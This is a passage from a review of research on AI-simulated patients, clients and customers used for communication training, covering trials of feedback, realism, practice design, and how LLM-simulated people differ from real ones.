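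| Noora, 2025 | 30 autistic people | Waitlist | Specialist on a video call | Suitable replies up from 17% to 51%, waitlist from 29% to 31% |
| MPathic-VR, 2017 | 421 medical students | Multimedia lesson | Actors | More empathy in an exam |
| Rehearsal, 2024 | 40 people | Lecture material | Person playing an opponent | Fewer competitive tactics, more cooperative ones |
| SOPHIE, 2025 | Health care students and professionals | No practice with SOPHIE | Person playing a patient | Better on three communication skills |
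| Virtual patients in a disaster course | 55 health workers | Live actors only | None (questionnaires and written cases) | No significant difference |
| AI patients against written cases | Health care students | Written cases | None (knowledge and case discussion) | Larger gain in knowledge |
| AI patients against videos, 2026 | 87 psychology students and trainee therapists | Role-play videos | None (self-ratings and a quiz) | No better than videos |
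| CBT Trainer, 2026 | 59 trainee therapists | None | None (self-ratings) | 25 of 30 respondents reported better skills |

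## Experiments that changed how people practiced

Most of the trials so far tested whole packages of training. To find out which part of a package improves skills, researchers have all participants practice but give different groups different versions of one part, such as the feedback, the realism of the partner or the mix of cases. These experiments are especially relevant to AI role-play partners, because designers have to decide whether and how the program should also comment on the learner's performance.

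### Practice with and without feedback

CARE is a website from Stanford University where novice counselors type to simulated patients. The patients run on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and follow rules that experienced counselors helped write, such as responding to encouragement with hesitation. A second model, trained on feedback from experts, comments on messages the learner has already sent. It identifies strengths and weaknesses, explains what the learner should have aimed for and offers an alternative reply.

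*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these comments make a difference. The researchers recruited 94 people in the United States and Britain with a background in psychology, social work, nursing or counseling but less than a year's experience. In a 75-minute session, each person read a short tutorial and then talked to three AI patients. The first was a man who felt alone after the holidays (10 minutes), the second a veteran who wanted to see his children again (20 minutes), and the third a young adult with low self-esteem (10 minutes). About half of the participants, chosen at random, could read the AI's comments during the second conversation, while the others practiced without them.

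Software then labeled every message in the first and last conversations, marking strong uses of empathy, questions and reflections (restating what clients have said or implied), as well as suggestions that needed improvement.

| Share of messages with | Change after practice alone | Change after practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 points | +5.4 points | 15 points (d = 0.72) |
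| Strong reflections | +1.4 | +3.7 | 2.3 (d = 0.20) |
| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6 | 4.1 (d = 0.22) |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.4 (d = 0.02) |

Empathy fell significantly among people who practiced alone (d = −0.52), and the difference between them and the feedback group was also significant. Reflections and questions improved significantly with feedback (d = 0.32 and 0.36, though the paper's introduction gives the higher figure as 0.39) but not without it. Louie and colleagues emphasize this contrast, but the two groups' gains in these skills did not differ significantly. The trial therefore clearly shows a benefit of feedback only for empathy.

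Both groups, with and without feedback, cut back on poor suggestions by nearly 6 points, so feedback cannot explain that change. Louie and colleagues attribute it to the AI patients, which were instructed to resist suggestions and so gave learners an immediate reason to make fewer of them. But the patients reacted the same way to warm and cold replies. Learners saw no benefit from kind remarks, and those without feedback gradually stopped making them.

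This account is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and the learners' comments only partly fit it. After the last conversation, 48% of those who had practiced alone said they had used suggestions well, compared with 14% of those who had received feedback. Some had kept rewording the same solution to win the patient over. They seem to have learned to gather more information before giving advice, rather than to give less advice. A direct test would randomly assign learners to patients who do or do not open up in response to empathy.

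The fall in empathy may also have had little to do with practice. Everyone met the three patients in the same order, and Louie and colleagues note that the last patient was less forthcoming about her feelings, which invited questions more than sympathy. If she caused the whole fall, practice alone did not reduce empathy, and feedback helped learners stay empathetic with a harder patient. In either case, the 15-point gap between the groups remains, because both groups talked to her.

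The scoring probably favored the feedback group somewhat. The software that labeled the messages was trained mostly on the same annotated conversations as the model that gave the feedback, so learners who followed the feedback were moving toward the definition of empathy used to score them. That definition is open to dispute. One participant who had worked with people with addictions objected that the program kept recommending empathy toward the veteran when a counselor should have been calling child protection services.

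Feedback can also frustrate people. Although 76% of participants found it helpful, one who received suggestions on six of seven replies concluded that "nothing's ever going to be right for this AI".

The CARE trial's main finding agrees with the Estonian police study, where practice with avatars helped only when it came with feedback. But the CARE trial did not test conversations with real people. A trial with more than 1,000 volunteer-style peer tutors in online courses comes closer to doing that, although it did not involve simulation.

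In *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026), two-thirds of the tutors received automated comments on their teaching after each session, and the rest got no feedback. The comments led tutors to use more of the recommended ways of encouraging learners to talk, and the learners reasoned more, but the balance of talk between tutors and learners did not change.

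### A coach, two short videos, or both

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, ran a much larger experiment on a website called Lend an Ear. They recruited 968 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each had three typed conversations of about four minutes with an AI partner playing someone with a problem, such as losing a job or having a parent with cancer. The problems came in random order, so a difficult last partner could not distort the results as in the CARE trial.

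The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Between conversations, one group received nothing, another watched two videos by a communication expert (57 and 35 seconds long), a third got written feedback from an AI coach and could ask it questions, and a fourth got both the videos and the coach. GPT-4o then scored all 2,904 conversations on six behaviors. Encouraging the partner to say more, validating emotions and showing understanding raised the score, while giving unsolicited advice, dismissing emotions and turning the conversation to oneself lowered it.

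A person's score varies from one conversation to the next even when their skill stays the same. Kumar and colleagues estimated this variation from the group without feedback and counted a change as reliable only if it was larger than chance would usually produce.

| Between conversations | Reliably improved | Reliably declined |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Videos | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| AI coach | 21.6% | 0.4% |
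| AI coach and videos | 26.3% | 0.4% |

If nobody's skill had changed, about 2.5% of people would still appear to improve and 2.5% to decline with this threshold. Practice alone therefore seems to have had almost no effect. This is another reason to suspect that the last patient contributed to the fall in empathy in the CARE trial, although Lend an Ear's conversations were shorter and its participants were not training as counselors.

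Even with both the coach and the videos, about three quarters of people did not reliably improve. This is partly because a four-minute conversation is a noisy measure, so a person has to improve a lot to count as reliably improved. Group averages are less noisy and show clearer gains of 0.55 standard deviations for the videos, 0.98 for the coach and 1.26 for both. But these figures use a standard deviation of 2.9 points, while people's scores in the first conversation had a standard deviation of 4.1. Using 4.1 instead, the gains are about 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9.

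The videos gave only 92 seconds of instruction but reduced unsolicited advice as much as the coach did, perhaps because anyone can apply the rule "don't give advice unless asked" without personal feedback. The coach was better at teaching people to draw out the partner, validate feelings and show understanding, which depend more on what the partner has just said.

People in the coach-only group copied one of the coach's recommended phrases in full in only 1.3% of conversations, though about a quarter of conversations contained a three-word fragment such as "it sounds like". The number of words and turns hardly changed.

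GPT-4o played the partner, gave the coaching and scored the result, with the same list of six behaviors used for coaching and scoring. People may therefore have learned only how to score well with GPT-4o. To check this, Kumar and colleagues showed 150 people pairs of conversations from the experiment and asked which would make someone with a problem feel more heard. When the scores differed by 1 point, raters chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, which is about chance. They chose it 73% of the time when the scores differed by 5 points, and 93% when they differed by 10.

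The score therefore captures something that people also value, but the coach's effect looks smaller when measured by raters' preferences. Kumar and colleagues say the coach's average gain of 2.9 points corresponds to an observer preferring the later conversation about two thirds of the time. The curve they fitted to the raters' choices implies about 58%. The raters were also outsiders reading the conversations, and nobody with a real problem talked to the participants, so the experiment doesn't show whether coached people are better at comforting a friend.

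### Do learners know when they have improved?

After each conversation on Lend an Ear, participants rated their own performance. In 87% of cases they thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while GPT-4o gave a comparable rating in 9%. A strict scorer could explain part of that gap, but not why people who rated themselves highly scored hardly any better than people who did not. Self-ratings accounted for less than 3% of the variation in scores on every behavior the researchers compared. People who described themselves as generally empathetic did not score higher either.

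In the CARE trial, people who practiced alone became more confident in listening, reflecting and asking open questions, by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 7 (d = 0.44), while their empathy scores fell. Their confidence ranked about 12 percentile points below their performance before practice and about 6 points above it afterwards. People who received feedback gained only 0.13 points of confidence in these skills, though the difference between the groups was not significant. A developer who measured only confidence would have had no reason to add the feedback.

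Louie and colleagues also found that the weakest performers overestimated themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. This can happen even if weak performers have no special blindness to their faults. When self-ratings and scores are nearly unrelated, the people with the lowest scores will have roughly average self-ratings, and so will seem overconfident.

*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) compared learners' ratings with what they did next. Twenty-five doctoral students used a spoken version of CARE for five weeks of a psychotherapy course. After each session, the software randomly assigned the student one of four kinds of review, which came with or without AI feedback and covered either the whole session or particular replies. In the most demanding version, students compared their reply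 with the AI's alternative, considered how the patient would have reacted to it and wrote a new reply. The students completed 171 sessions, and repeating the random assignment after each one meant that a small class could provide many comparisons.

Ratings were highest after this most demanding review, averaging 5.90 out of 7. That was 1.29 points higher than after reflection on the whole session without feedback (95% interval 0.29 to 2.29). Neither AI feedback nor reflection on particular replies raised ratings on its own. But in the session after the most demanding review, the share of students' messages with strong questions was about 13 percentage points lower (interval 1 to 25).

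Louie and colleagues suggest that students were challenging the AI's advice and trying other approaches. When students reviewed replies with AI feedback and wrote a revision, they blended the AI's version with their own twice as often as they copied it. There is also a serious possibility that the result was due to chance, because the researchers made 12 comparisons (three kinds of review, each on four skills). Asking fewer questions may not mean the students got worse. The course was about the relationship between therapist and client, and a therapist whose client is angry with her may do better to acknowledge the anger than to ask about it.

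The ratings also have problems. Students gave them after only 91 of the 171 sessions, and the two questions were about the value of the practice session, not the review. Students completed the reflections on particular replies in 16 of 88 sessions, so many probably rated an activity they had skipped. A software fault also hid the reflection questions in about half of the whole-session cases. The researchers excluded those cases, and including them reduced the lead in ratings from 1.29 points to 1.00.

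The trial is therefore weak evidence that the activity made students worse. But it shows why high ratings aren't enough to judge whether practice helps, since the possible decline appeared only in the recordings.

Ratings are more useful for predicting whether people will accept a tool. Converse, Louie and colleagues (2026) surveyed students in the same course sequence for *Classroom Integration of AI-Simulated Patients and Automated Feedback in Doctoral Psychotherapy Training*. The students preferred human feedback to AI feedback. They also preferred recorded video cases to AI patients because the people in the videos seemed more real and expressive, though many pointed out that only the AI patients could respond to them. Teachers need to know this, but students' preferences don't show which kind of practice teaches more.

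### How realistic does practice have to be?

Realism often adds little to learning, though students may prefer a realistic partner. *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012) reviewed 24 studies that compared high-fidelity simulators, some costing nearly $100,000, with simpler ones. Learners practiced listening to the heart and lungs, performing surgical techniques or managing emergencies such as a cardiac arrest. They did better with either kind of simulator than with no training, but nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the more realistic one, and the average differences were 1% to 2%.

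These skills are mainly physical or procedural, so the result may not hold for conversation, where people get much of their information from faces and voices. But it undermines the common argument that a more realistic-looking simulator must teach better.

*Reconsidering fidelity in simulation based training* proposes dropping the word "fidelity" and separating physical resemblance from how well the simulator's workings match those of the real task. The CARE patients show why this distinction matters. At least 88 of the 94 participants found each patient authentic, yet the patients did not respond to empathy, the skill learners were supposed to practice. One participant also noticed that the patient politely refused every suggestion, whereas many real people would pretend to agree to end the discussion.

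In the interview study *Authentic roles matter*, anesthesiologists and intensive-care nurses felt that training in their own workplace made it easier to apply what they learned. The researchers did not test whether it did.

*Influence of using simulated or real patients on undergraduate medical students* (Britz, Koch and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of practicing among 146 medical students in Frankfurt, in a lesson on taking histories and explaining operations. One group practiced with actors, another with actors whom the students and their tutors believed to be real patients, and a third with real patients who described their own illnesses. Five to 12 weeks later, examiners who did not know which group each student had been in found no significant differences in the students' communication.

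Using disguised actors allowed the study to separate the effect of a real patient from the effect of believing that the patient is real. Neither seemed to matter. But Britz and colleagues planned the study to detect only a large effect, nearly one standard deviation between the best and worst groups. The dean's office assigned whole teaching groups rather than randomizing individual students. Students had probably also talked to other patients before the exam, which could have evened out any early differences. The study makes a large advantage for real patients unlikely, but its conclusion that the two methods are "equivalent" is too strong.

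### Actors or classmates

Actors are more convincing practice partners than classmates, but they also cost more. In *Cost-effectiveness of peer role play and standardized patients in undergraduate communication training* (2015), Bosse, Nickel and colleagues randomly assigned 69 medical students in a German pediatrics course to practice nine conversations with parents of sick children, with either actors or fellow students playing the parents. Both groups had the same tutors, cases and training time.

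In an exam with actors playing parents, students who had practiced with classmates scored 81.6%, compared with 78.0% for those who had practiced with actors (p = 0.021). The classmate group did especially well at understanding the parents' point of view. This is surprising because the other group had trained with the same kind of partner they met in the exam. The likely explanation is that students who role-play with each other also play the parent. A student who has just sat through a hurried explanation of her imaginary child's illness may explain it more carefully when she plays the doctor. Someone who practices only with a chatbot that plays the parent misses this experience.

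Role-play also took less of staff and actors' time, 112 hours instead of 172, including the exam. The same students found role-play realistic, rating it 5.60 out of 6 for realism, compared with 5.53 for the actors (Bosse, Nickel and colleagues, 2010, *Peer role-play and standardised patients in communication training*).

The teacher may matter as much as the practice partner. Herchenröther, Tiedemann and colleagues (2021), in *Which teaching method is more effective in a communication course*, randomly divided 144 medical students in Würzburg into three groups. Students who practiced mainly with actors had a median exam score of 86.9% when a lecturer taught them and 78.2% when an older student did. Those who mostly did role-play, also taught by an older student, had a median of 85.8%. Perhaps a tutor who is still learning finds it harder to turn a difficult scene with an actor into a lesson.

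These differences are less certain than they look because the analysis covered only 98 of the students, and the researchers used one-sided tests without correcting for the number of comparisons. Much of the lecturer's advantage came from questions about risks and social circumstances. For example, 89% of the lecturer's students offered help with quitting smoking, compared with half of the tutor's students who had practiced with actors. If the lecturer happened to stress this point, that could explain much of the gap.

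Students' impressions were again unreliable. In Herchenröther and colleagues' study, how much students thought they had learned was unrelated to their exam scores. Most students (86%) agreed at least partly that they wanted more practice with actors, while 38% said the same about role-play.

Practicing professionals may not need to train with actors either. In *Teaching motivational interviewing*, Lane, Hood and Rollnick (2008) concluded that role-play taught this counseling style as effectively as simulated patients did.

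The main evidence in favor of actors concerns attitudes. *The Use of Simulated Patients Is more Effective than Student Role Playing* (Gorski, Prokop-Dorner and colleagues, 2022) compared successive classes at a medical school in Kraków. Students who had trained with actors scored 4.0 on a questionnaire about patient-centered attitudes, compared with 2.9 for an earlier class that had used role-play and 2.7 for one that had taken no communication course. The difference is large, but the classes studied in different years, and 43% of the class that trained with actors declined to take part, compared with 25% of the role-play class. If students with little interest in communication were more likely to decline, training with actors would look more effective than it was. The lead researcher also coordinated the school's simulated-patient program.

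Gorski and colleagues interviewed six of the students who had worked with actors. The students said they tried harder with a stranger, and one recalled that her group "started to rebel" when it had to return to role-play. Greater motivation is an advantage in a course that students can skip or take lightly. Actors may also be worth the money for scenes that classmates can't play convincingly or safely, such as an outburst of anger or news of a death. For ordinary interviews, the randomized trials give a school little reason to pay for actors.

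### Variety, difficulty and spacing

A simulator's designer also has to choose the cases, their order and the time between sessions. *Comparative effectiveness of instructional design features in simulation-based education* (2013) provides the broadest evidence on these choices. It pooled 289 studies with 18,971 trainees in the health professions, each comparing one form of simulation with another. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that results were better with the feature.

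| Feature of practice | Studies | Effect on skills | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of difficulty | 20 | 0.68 | below 0.001 |
| Repetition | 7 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Spread over time | 6 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| Feedback | 80 | 0.44 | below 0.001 |
| More time | 23 | 0.34 | 0.005 |
| Varied clinical cases | 16 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Training in groups | 8 | −0.22 | 0.09 |

The ranking is rough, because results usually varied widely between studies and some rows include only a few studies. The training also relied on technology such as manikins and surgical simulators. The ranking doesn't show, for example, that spacing matters more than feedback for a counselor, when one figure comes from 6 studies and the other from 80.

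The small estimated effect of varied cases is unexpected, because mixed practice helped the baseball players in games, and variety should likewise prepare clinicians for different patients. Perhaps many studies tested learners on cases much like the ones they had practiced, which would hide the benefit. The pooled result is consistent with either a useful effect or no effect, so designers who add more characters are relying mainly on theory.

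Practicing with a range of difficulty, meaning both easier and harder tasks, has better support, but this does not show that tasks should get harder step by step, as they do in the job interviews with Molly Porter. *Thrive or overload?* tested the starting difficulty more directly by having novices practice lumbar punctures (taking fluid from the spine with a needle) on either a simple or a complex simulated task. Novices who practiced the simple task performed better during training and when retested on it later, and they felt less mental strain. When everyone moved to a more complex task, performance fell and the simple-task group lost its lead, although it still made fewer mistakes in keeping the needle sterile (d = 0.80).

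Starting with a simple task did no lasting harm and may have helped with one important habit, but the early lead was weak evidence of how learners would cope with a harder case. A student's early progress with a cooperative chatbot patient could be equally weak evidence. A program can check by ending the course with an unfamiliar, less cooperative patient and comparing learners on that conversation instead of on their progress with the easy ones.

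Some evidence suggests that spaced practice also helps outside the simulator. *Simulation instructional design features with differences in clinical outcomes*, a narrative review, lists spaced practice among the few features linked to differences in clinical outcomes, along with training in pairs, training in the workplace, and exercises in which learners make mistakes and recover from them. The review found that no type of simulator was clearly better than the others.

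AI role-play partners should make it easy to space out practice, but in the CARE trial and Lend an Ear, people did all their practice in one sitting and were tested immediately. Students in the classroom trial could spread their sessions over five weeks, but they chose the timing themselves, so we can't separate the effect of spacing from that of diligence. A trial could cheaply settle whether spacing helps by giving everyone the same six conversations, randomly assigning half the learners to hold them in one afternoon and half over six weeks, and testing both groups with a real person a month after their last session.

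## How simulated people differ from real ones

A practice partner teaches partly through its reactions, so it matters how closely they match a real person's. Most studies comparing AI-simulated people with real ones were done to check a method of testing AI agents, such as customer-service chatbots. Developers often test an agent by having a second AI model play the customer, and researchers wanted to know whether an agent that does well in these tests will also do well with the public. AI role-play partners use similar models and prompts, so the findings may apply to training, but this is an inference because few of the studies involved a human learner.

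### Customers who did not buy

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses data from 2,790 text conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers, who were parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

Chen took 374 of the conversations, about half of them with buyers, and stopped each at up to three points. At each point, a simulator built on the model Claude received a profile of the parent and the real conversation so far, then wrote the parent's next message. Another AI model labeled the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying. Both messages followed the same history, so the agent's earlier behavior could not explain a difference between them.

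| Next message | Non-buyers, real | Non-buyers, simulated | Buyers, real | Buyers, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Deliberating | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

One real parent wrote "Busy" where the simulated parent asked "How much?" In both the real and simulated versions, 4.3% of non-buyers' messages sounded ready to pay, but the simulated people kept considering offers that real people were turning down. Chen calls the missing quality decision fidelity, meaning that simulated people make decisions as real people do, whether or not they also sound like them.

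Chen tried to correct the simulator by telling it that it may lose interest, stall or not answer. On a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (ready to pay), the original simulator placed non-buyers 0.40 points too high and buyers 0.09 too high, a difference of 0.30. With the new instruction, non-buyers were 0.10 too high and buyers 0.19 too low. The difference was still 0.29, and Chen concluded that the instruction had only moved the error from one group to the other.

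But even a perfect simulator would show this kind of difference. Suppose that after the same history, half of all parents lose interest and half go on to buy. A perfect simulator would show interest half the time, because it couldn't tell from the history which kind of parent it was simulating. It would seem too interested when compared with the parents who left and not interested enough when compared with those who bought. The instructed simulator erred in the same directions. If we weight the two groups by their real shares of the customers (72% and 28%), its errors almost cancel out, so the instruction may have helped more than Chen allows.

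The original simulator does overstate people's interest, however. With the same weights, about 22.5% of real messages show resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and about 25% of real messages show deliberation, compared with 42% of simulated ones. A simulator based on DeepSeek made similar errors.

The study covers one service in one country. No person checked the labels, though a second AI model relabeled part of the data and found the same pattern. Chen could compare only messages that real parents had sent, so the comparison misses the most complete form of refusal, which is when a parent stops replying.

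### A partner that rewards the wrong tactic

The gap between simulated and real customers depended on what the agent had just done. After a sales pitch, simulated customers deliberated 75% of the time and real ones 45%. After a neutral question, simulated customers deliberated 5% of the time and real ones 4%.

This could mislead a learner. Suppose Ben, a sales trainee, is choosing between pitching and listening. The figures for pitching come from Chen, while the figure for listening is invented and is the same in both settings.

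| Tactic | Simulated customers who deliberate | Real customers who deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Pitching | 75% | 45% |
| Listening (invented figure) | 60% | 60% |

Ben tries pitching and listening 20 times each on the simulator. Pitching gets 75% of the simulated customers to consider the offer and listening gets 60%, so he learns to pitch. With real customers, pitching would get 45% to consider the offer and listening would get 60%. Ben's lesson is correct for the simulator but makes him worse at his job, and more practice on the simulator would only make him more confident in it.

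Ben chooses the wrong tactic because the simulator inflates the success rate of pitching more than that of listening. Inflating both equally would do less harm. If listening also gained 30 points, it would score 90% against 75% for pitching, and Ben would choose correctly, though he would expect too much of real customers.

The example depends on the invented figure. If listening worked on only 30% of real customers and the simulator reproduced that rate, pitching would be the better choice in both settings. Chen did not measure listening, and a customer who deliberates may still not buy. The calculation shows how a simulator can teach the wrong tactic, but not how often this happens.

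### Simulated customers beside people playing customers

Larger comparisons have used people who were paid to play customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 451 people and 31 simulators the same 165 tasks, such as returning an order or changing a flight, and had the same AI agent serve them all. They combined measures of behavior, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

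The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people but in up to 77.8% with simulators. One reason may be that simulated customers give more information up front. Their first message may include a full name, email address, order number and date, while a real customer might say only that she needs help with a return. Simulated customers like these give a trainee little practice at drawing information out of people.

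*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Both studies found that simulated customers were much more polite than people.

| Share of customers' messages | Simulated | People |
|---|---|---|
| Very short (Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o) | 1% | 29% |
| Polite wording (Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o) | 49% | 15% |
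| Polite wording (Seshadri and colleagues) | 39% | 20% |
| Containing a question (Seshadri and colleagues) | 19% | 10% |

Simulated customers can also be harder for an agent than real ones. Seshadri and colleagues sorted 18 shopping tasks by how often an agent had succeeded with a simulated customer in five attempts. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with real American customers 39% of the time. But on tasks where it had always failed, it succeeded with Americans 31% of the time. Some of that improvement is regression to the mean, because the researchers picked those tasks for their five failures in five attempts. Across all levels of difficulty, success rates with simulated and American customers differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points.

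Failures also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with real customers and 45 with simulated ones. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with real customers and 40% of those with simulated ones. Real people misunderstood their task or did only part of it. Pharmacists and call-center agents deal with such confusion in much of their work, and a simulator that follows its instructions precisely gives them less practice at it.

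Results also depend on which model plays the simulated person. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. A learner's score could likewise rise because a developer had switched models. Zhou and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's capability and its realism as a customer outside OpenAI's GPT series. In a small test, they also rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the flaws they had found, but its realism index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 because some behaviors moved closer to people's while others moved further away.

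The people in these two studies were also acting. Chen points out that someone paid to return a jacket never decides whether returning it is worth the trouble, so such comparisons can't test whether simulated customers make the same decisions as real ones. They are better evidence about how customers talk and share information.

### How simulators react to bad service

Learners make mistakes, so a practice partner has to react properly to poor treatment as well as good. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, tested this with 897 people, who held 4,146 conversations with AI assistants while shopping for clothes. About a fifth of the conversations were with an assistant that the researchers had made unhelpful and confusing. People reported more frustration and less satisfaction with that assistant.

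The researchers, who work at Google, then built three kinds of simulated shopper. The first had only written instructions, which allowed it to leave if it got too annoyed. The second also received examples of similar human conversations, and the third was trained on human conversations. In the main test, the second and third had data only from people who had met the good assistant. When they met the bad one, they still showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. The shopper with only written instructions adapted less realistically.

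This is encouraging for training because it suggests that data from real conversations can improve a simulated partner's reactions even to behavior missing from the data. But programs could still easily recognize the improved shoppers as simulated. One trained to detect simulated conversations was right 99% of the time, and a much simpler one that looked only at words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time.

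### Simulated patients who resemble each other

AI patients usually get the medical facts right. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared them with human simulated patients who had respiratory complaints, and found the clinical content fairly close. But the AI patients used a wider vocabulary and fewer hesitations, fillers and interjections than the humans did. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) also describes ordinary AI patients as too formal and not emotional enough. When an anxious patient simulated with its more elaborate design was told that his stomach examination could wait, he objected that the delay might leave the cause unclear.

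Simulated patients can be too similar to one another and report too many symptoms at once. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models, told to answer psychiatric questionnaires as patients with a stated severity of illness, with real people who had the same total scores. The real people differed from one another 1.5 to 11 times as much as the simulated patients did. On a standard depression questionnaire, the models reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99% of high-scoring responses, compared with 47% to 62% for real people.

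Pretending alone does not explain this. The researchers also had data on students told to fake the effects of an injury for money. The fakers answered "not at all" about 90% as often as injured students with the same totals, while no model playing an injured student did so more than 37% as often.

A real depressed patient may sleep badly and have lost interest in everything, yet feel no guilt and concentrate well. A trainee who sees only simulated patients with every symptom could do well by assuming each symptom is present, and would not learn to check which ones are absent. The best remedy was to give the model a real person's pattern of symptoms and have it supply only the words. In interviews, this restored half to two thirds of the missing variation.

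Simulated patients can also misrepresent whole groups. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) defines a stereotype as uniformity combined with bias, and there is some evidence that simulations are biased as well as uniform. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025) found that models represented women and less educated patients less well than others, and warns that models tend to portray a group as outsiders see it. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, success rates with simulated customers differed from those with real customers by an average of 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 12 points for speakers of Standard American English. If the same holds in medicine, trainees will be least prepared for the patients that simulators represent worst.

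### Clients who open up too soon

Most simulated clients also cooperate too readily. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated depressed patients with people in crowd-sourced and acted conversations. More than 40% of the people were still describing their problem in a repetitive, stuck way throughout the first 16 turns. Simulated patients moved on by about the third turn, and their moods improved on similar schedules. Twenty mental health professionals largely agreed with the benchmark about which simulated patients were more realistic. However, the counselor in the simulated conversations was also an AI model, and may have caused some of the rapid progress by being unusually soothing.

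In a German study, *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026), trainees counselled fellow students playing clients in 64 typed sessions and AI clients in 74. The AI clients disclosed their problems sooner and moved on to solutions. Trainees used 12% of their sentences to steer the conversation with AI clients, compared with 23% with fellow students. They used 36% to restate or clarify facts with AI clients, compared with 26% with fellow students.

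Trainees may therefore practice a different mix of skills with an AI client, and get about half as much practice at keeping a session on course. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign trainees to a type of client, some of those who used the AI came from another university, and the model, Mixtral 8x7B, is old. Fellow students are also only stand-ins for real clients.

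In *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025), counselors noticed the same weakness in a system called SimPatient. They praised its realism but wanted more resistance and ambivalence, because most of its patients seemed ready to change. Easy patients may also make AI doctors look more skilled than they are. *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) reports that as researchers made simulated patients less forthcoming and less clear, an AI doctor gathered less of the relevant information and made fewer correct diagnoses. But the AI doctor showed more empathy when patients were unclear or emotional.

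Developers can design simulated clients to resist, and *Beyond Compliance* (2026) describes one such client. But how much a client resists has to depend on what the learner does. If a client stays just as resistant when the learner is warm, learners may stop showing warmth, which is one possible explanation for the fall in empathy in the CARE trial.

### Losing the role

Simulated people sometimes stop playing their part. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the SalesLLM scenarios, found that simulated customers began to act like the seller at a rate of 17.4% with GPT-4o and 8.8% with a smaller model that the researchers had trained on more than 8,000 sales conversations. The researchers attribute the problem to training general-purpose models to be helpful assistants, which also makes them wordy and formal. One of the simulators that Zhou and colleagues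 tested sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

A model is more likely to leave its role at some point in a long conversation than in a short one. If the chance were 1% in each reply, it would happen at least once in about 18% of conversations with 20 replies. *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht, 2026) presents 164 test cases for simulated counseling clients. In some, the counselor repeats a question, is rude or asks for the longest river in the world. Such tests can catch a client that answers out of character, but each one covers a single reply, so they don't show whether a client would stay in character for an hour.

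### Voice, face and silence

Spoken practice has some of what typed practice lacks. Bossio-Botero, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment*, had five experienced clinicians each interview four AI patients by voice and rate the patients' depression. The clinicians judged the dialogue realistic in 19 of the 20 interviews, and their total scores agreed closely with one another. This consistency is useful for training people to use a rating scale, since every trainee can interview the same patient.

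However, their scores differed from the intended ones by nearly 6 points out of 60 on average, and were usually too high. The researchers suspect that the patients described their symptoms more vividly than the intended severity required. Only one interview seemed unrealistic, because the clinician found the patient too talkative for someone severely depressed. The researchers did not test whether practice with the system improves anyone's interviewing. They all work at Brooklyn Health, which funded the study.

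The patients had no face or body, although one item on the scale rates how sad the patient looks. The program also answers each time the clinician speaks, so clinicians get little practice waiting through a silence. Newer systems fill some of these gaps. For example, the one in *Toward Accessible Psychotherapy Training Using AI-Driven Interactive Patient Avatars* (2026) gives the patient a visible body and a voice.

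Even with an expressive face or voice, a simulated person would still need to express the right emotions. *Feel the Difference?* (2025) compared AI-generated sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy with real ones. The generated sessions were fluent and well structured, but real counselors and clients were more restrained, and their emotional tone fluctuated more.

### Looking real and reacting correctly

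Clinicians often find simulated patients convincing. Therapists who tried the quarreling couple in *Simulating Couple Conflict* (2026) said it resisted their interventions, and one called it "far more realistic" than role-play with peers. In Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and Huang's *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026), participants tried to tell AI patients' replies from those of real patients. They identified the AI replies less often than they would have by chance.

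These judgments are compatible with the flaws above because a judge of realism asks whether a real person could have said something. A parent could naturally write "How much?" to a matchmaker. The error appears only when we compare many replies and find that simulated parents ask about the price where real ones say they are busy. Similarly, one patient with every symptom of depression may be believable, but a large group of such patients would not be.

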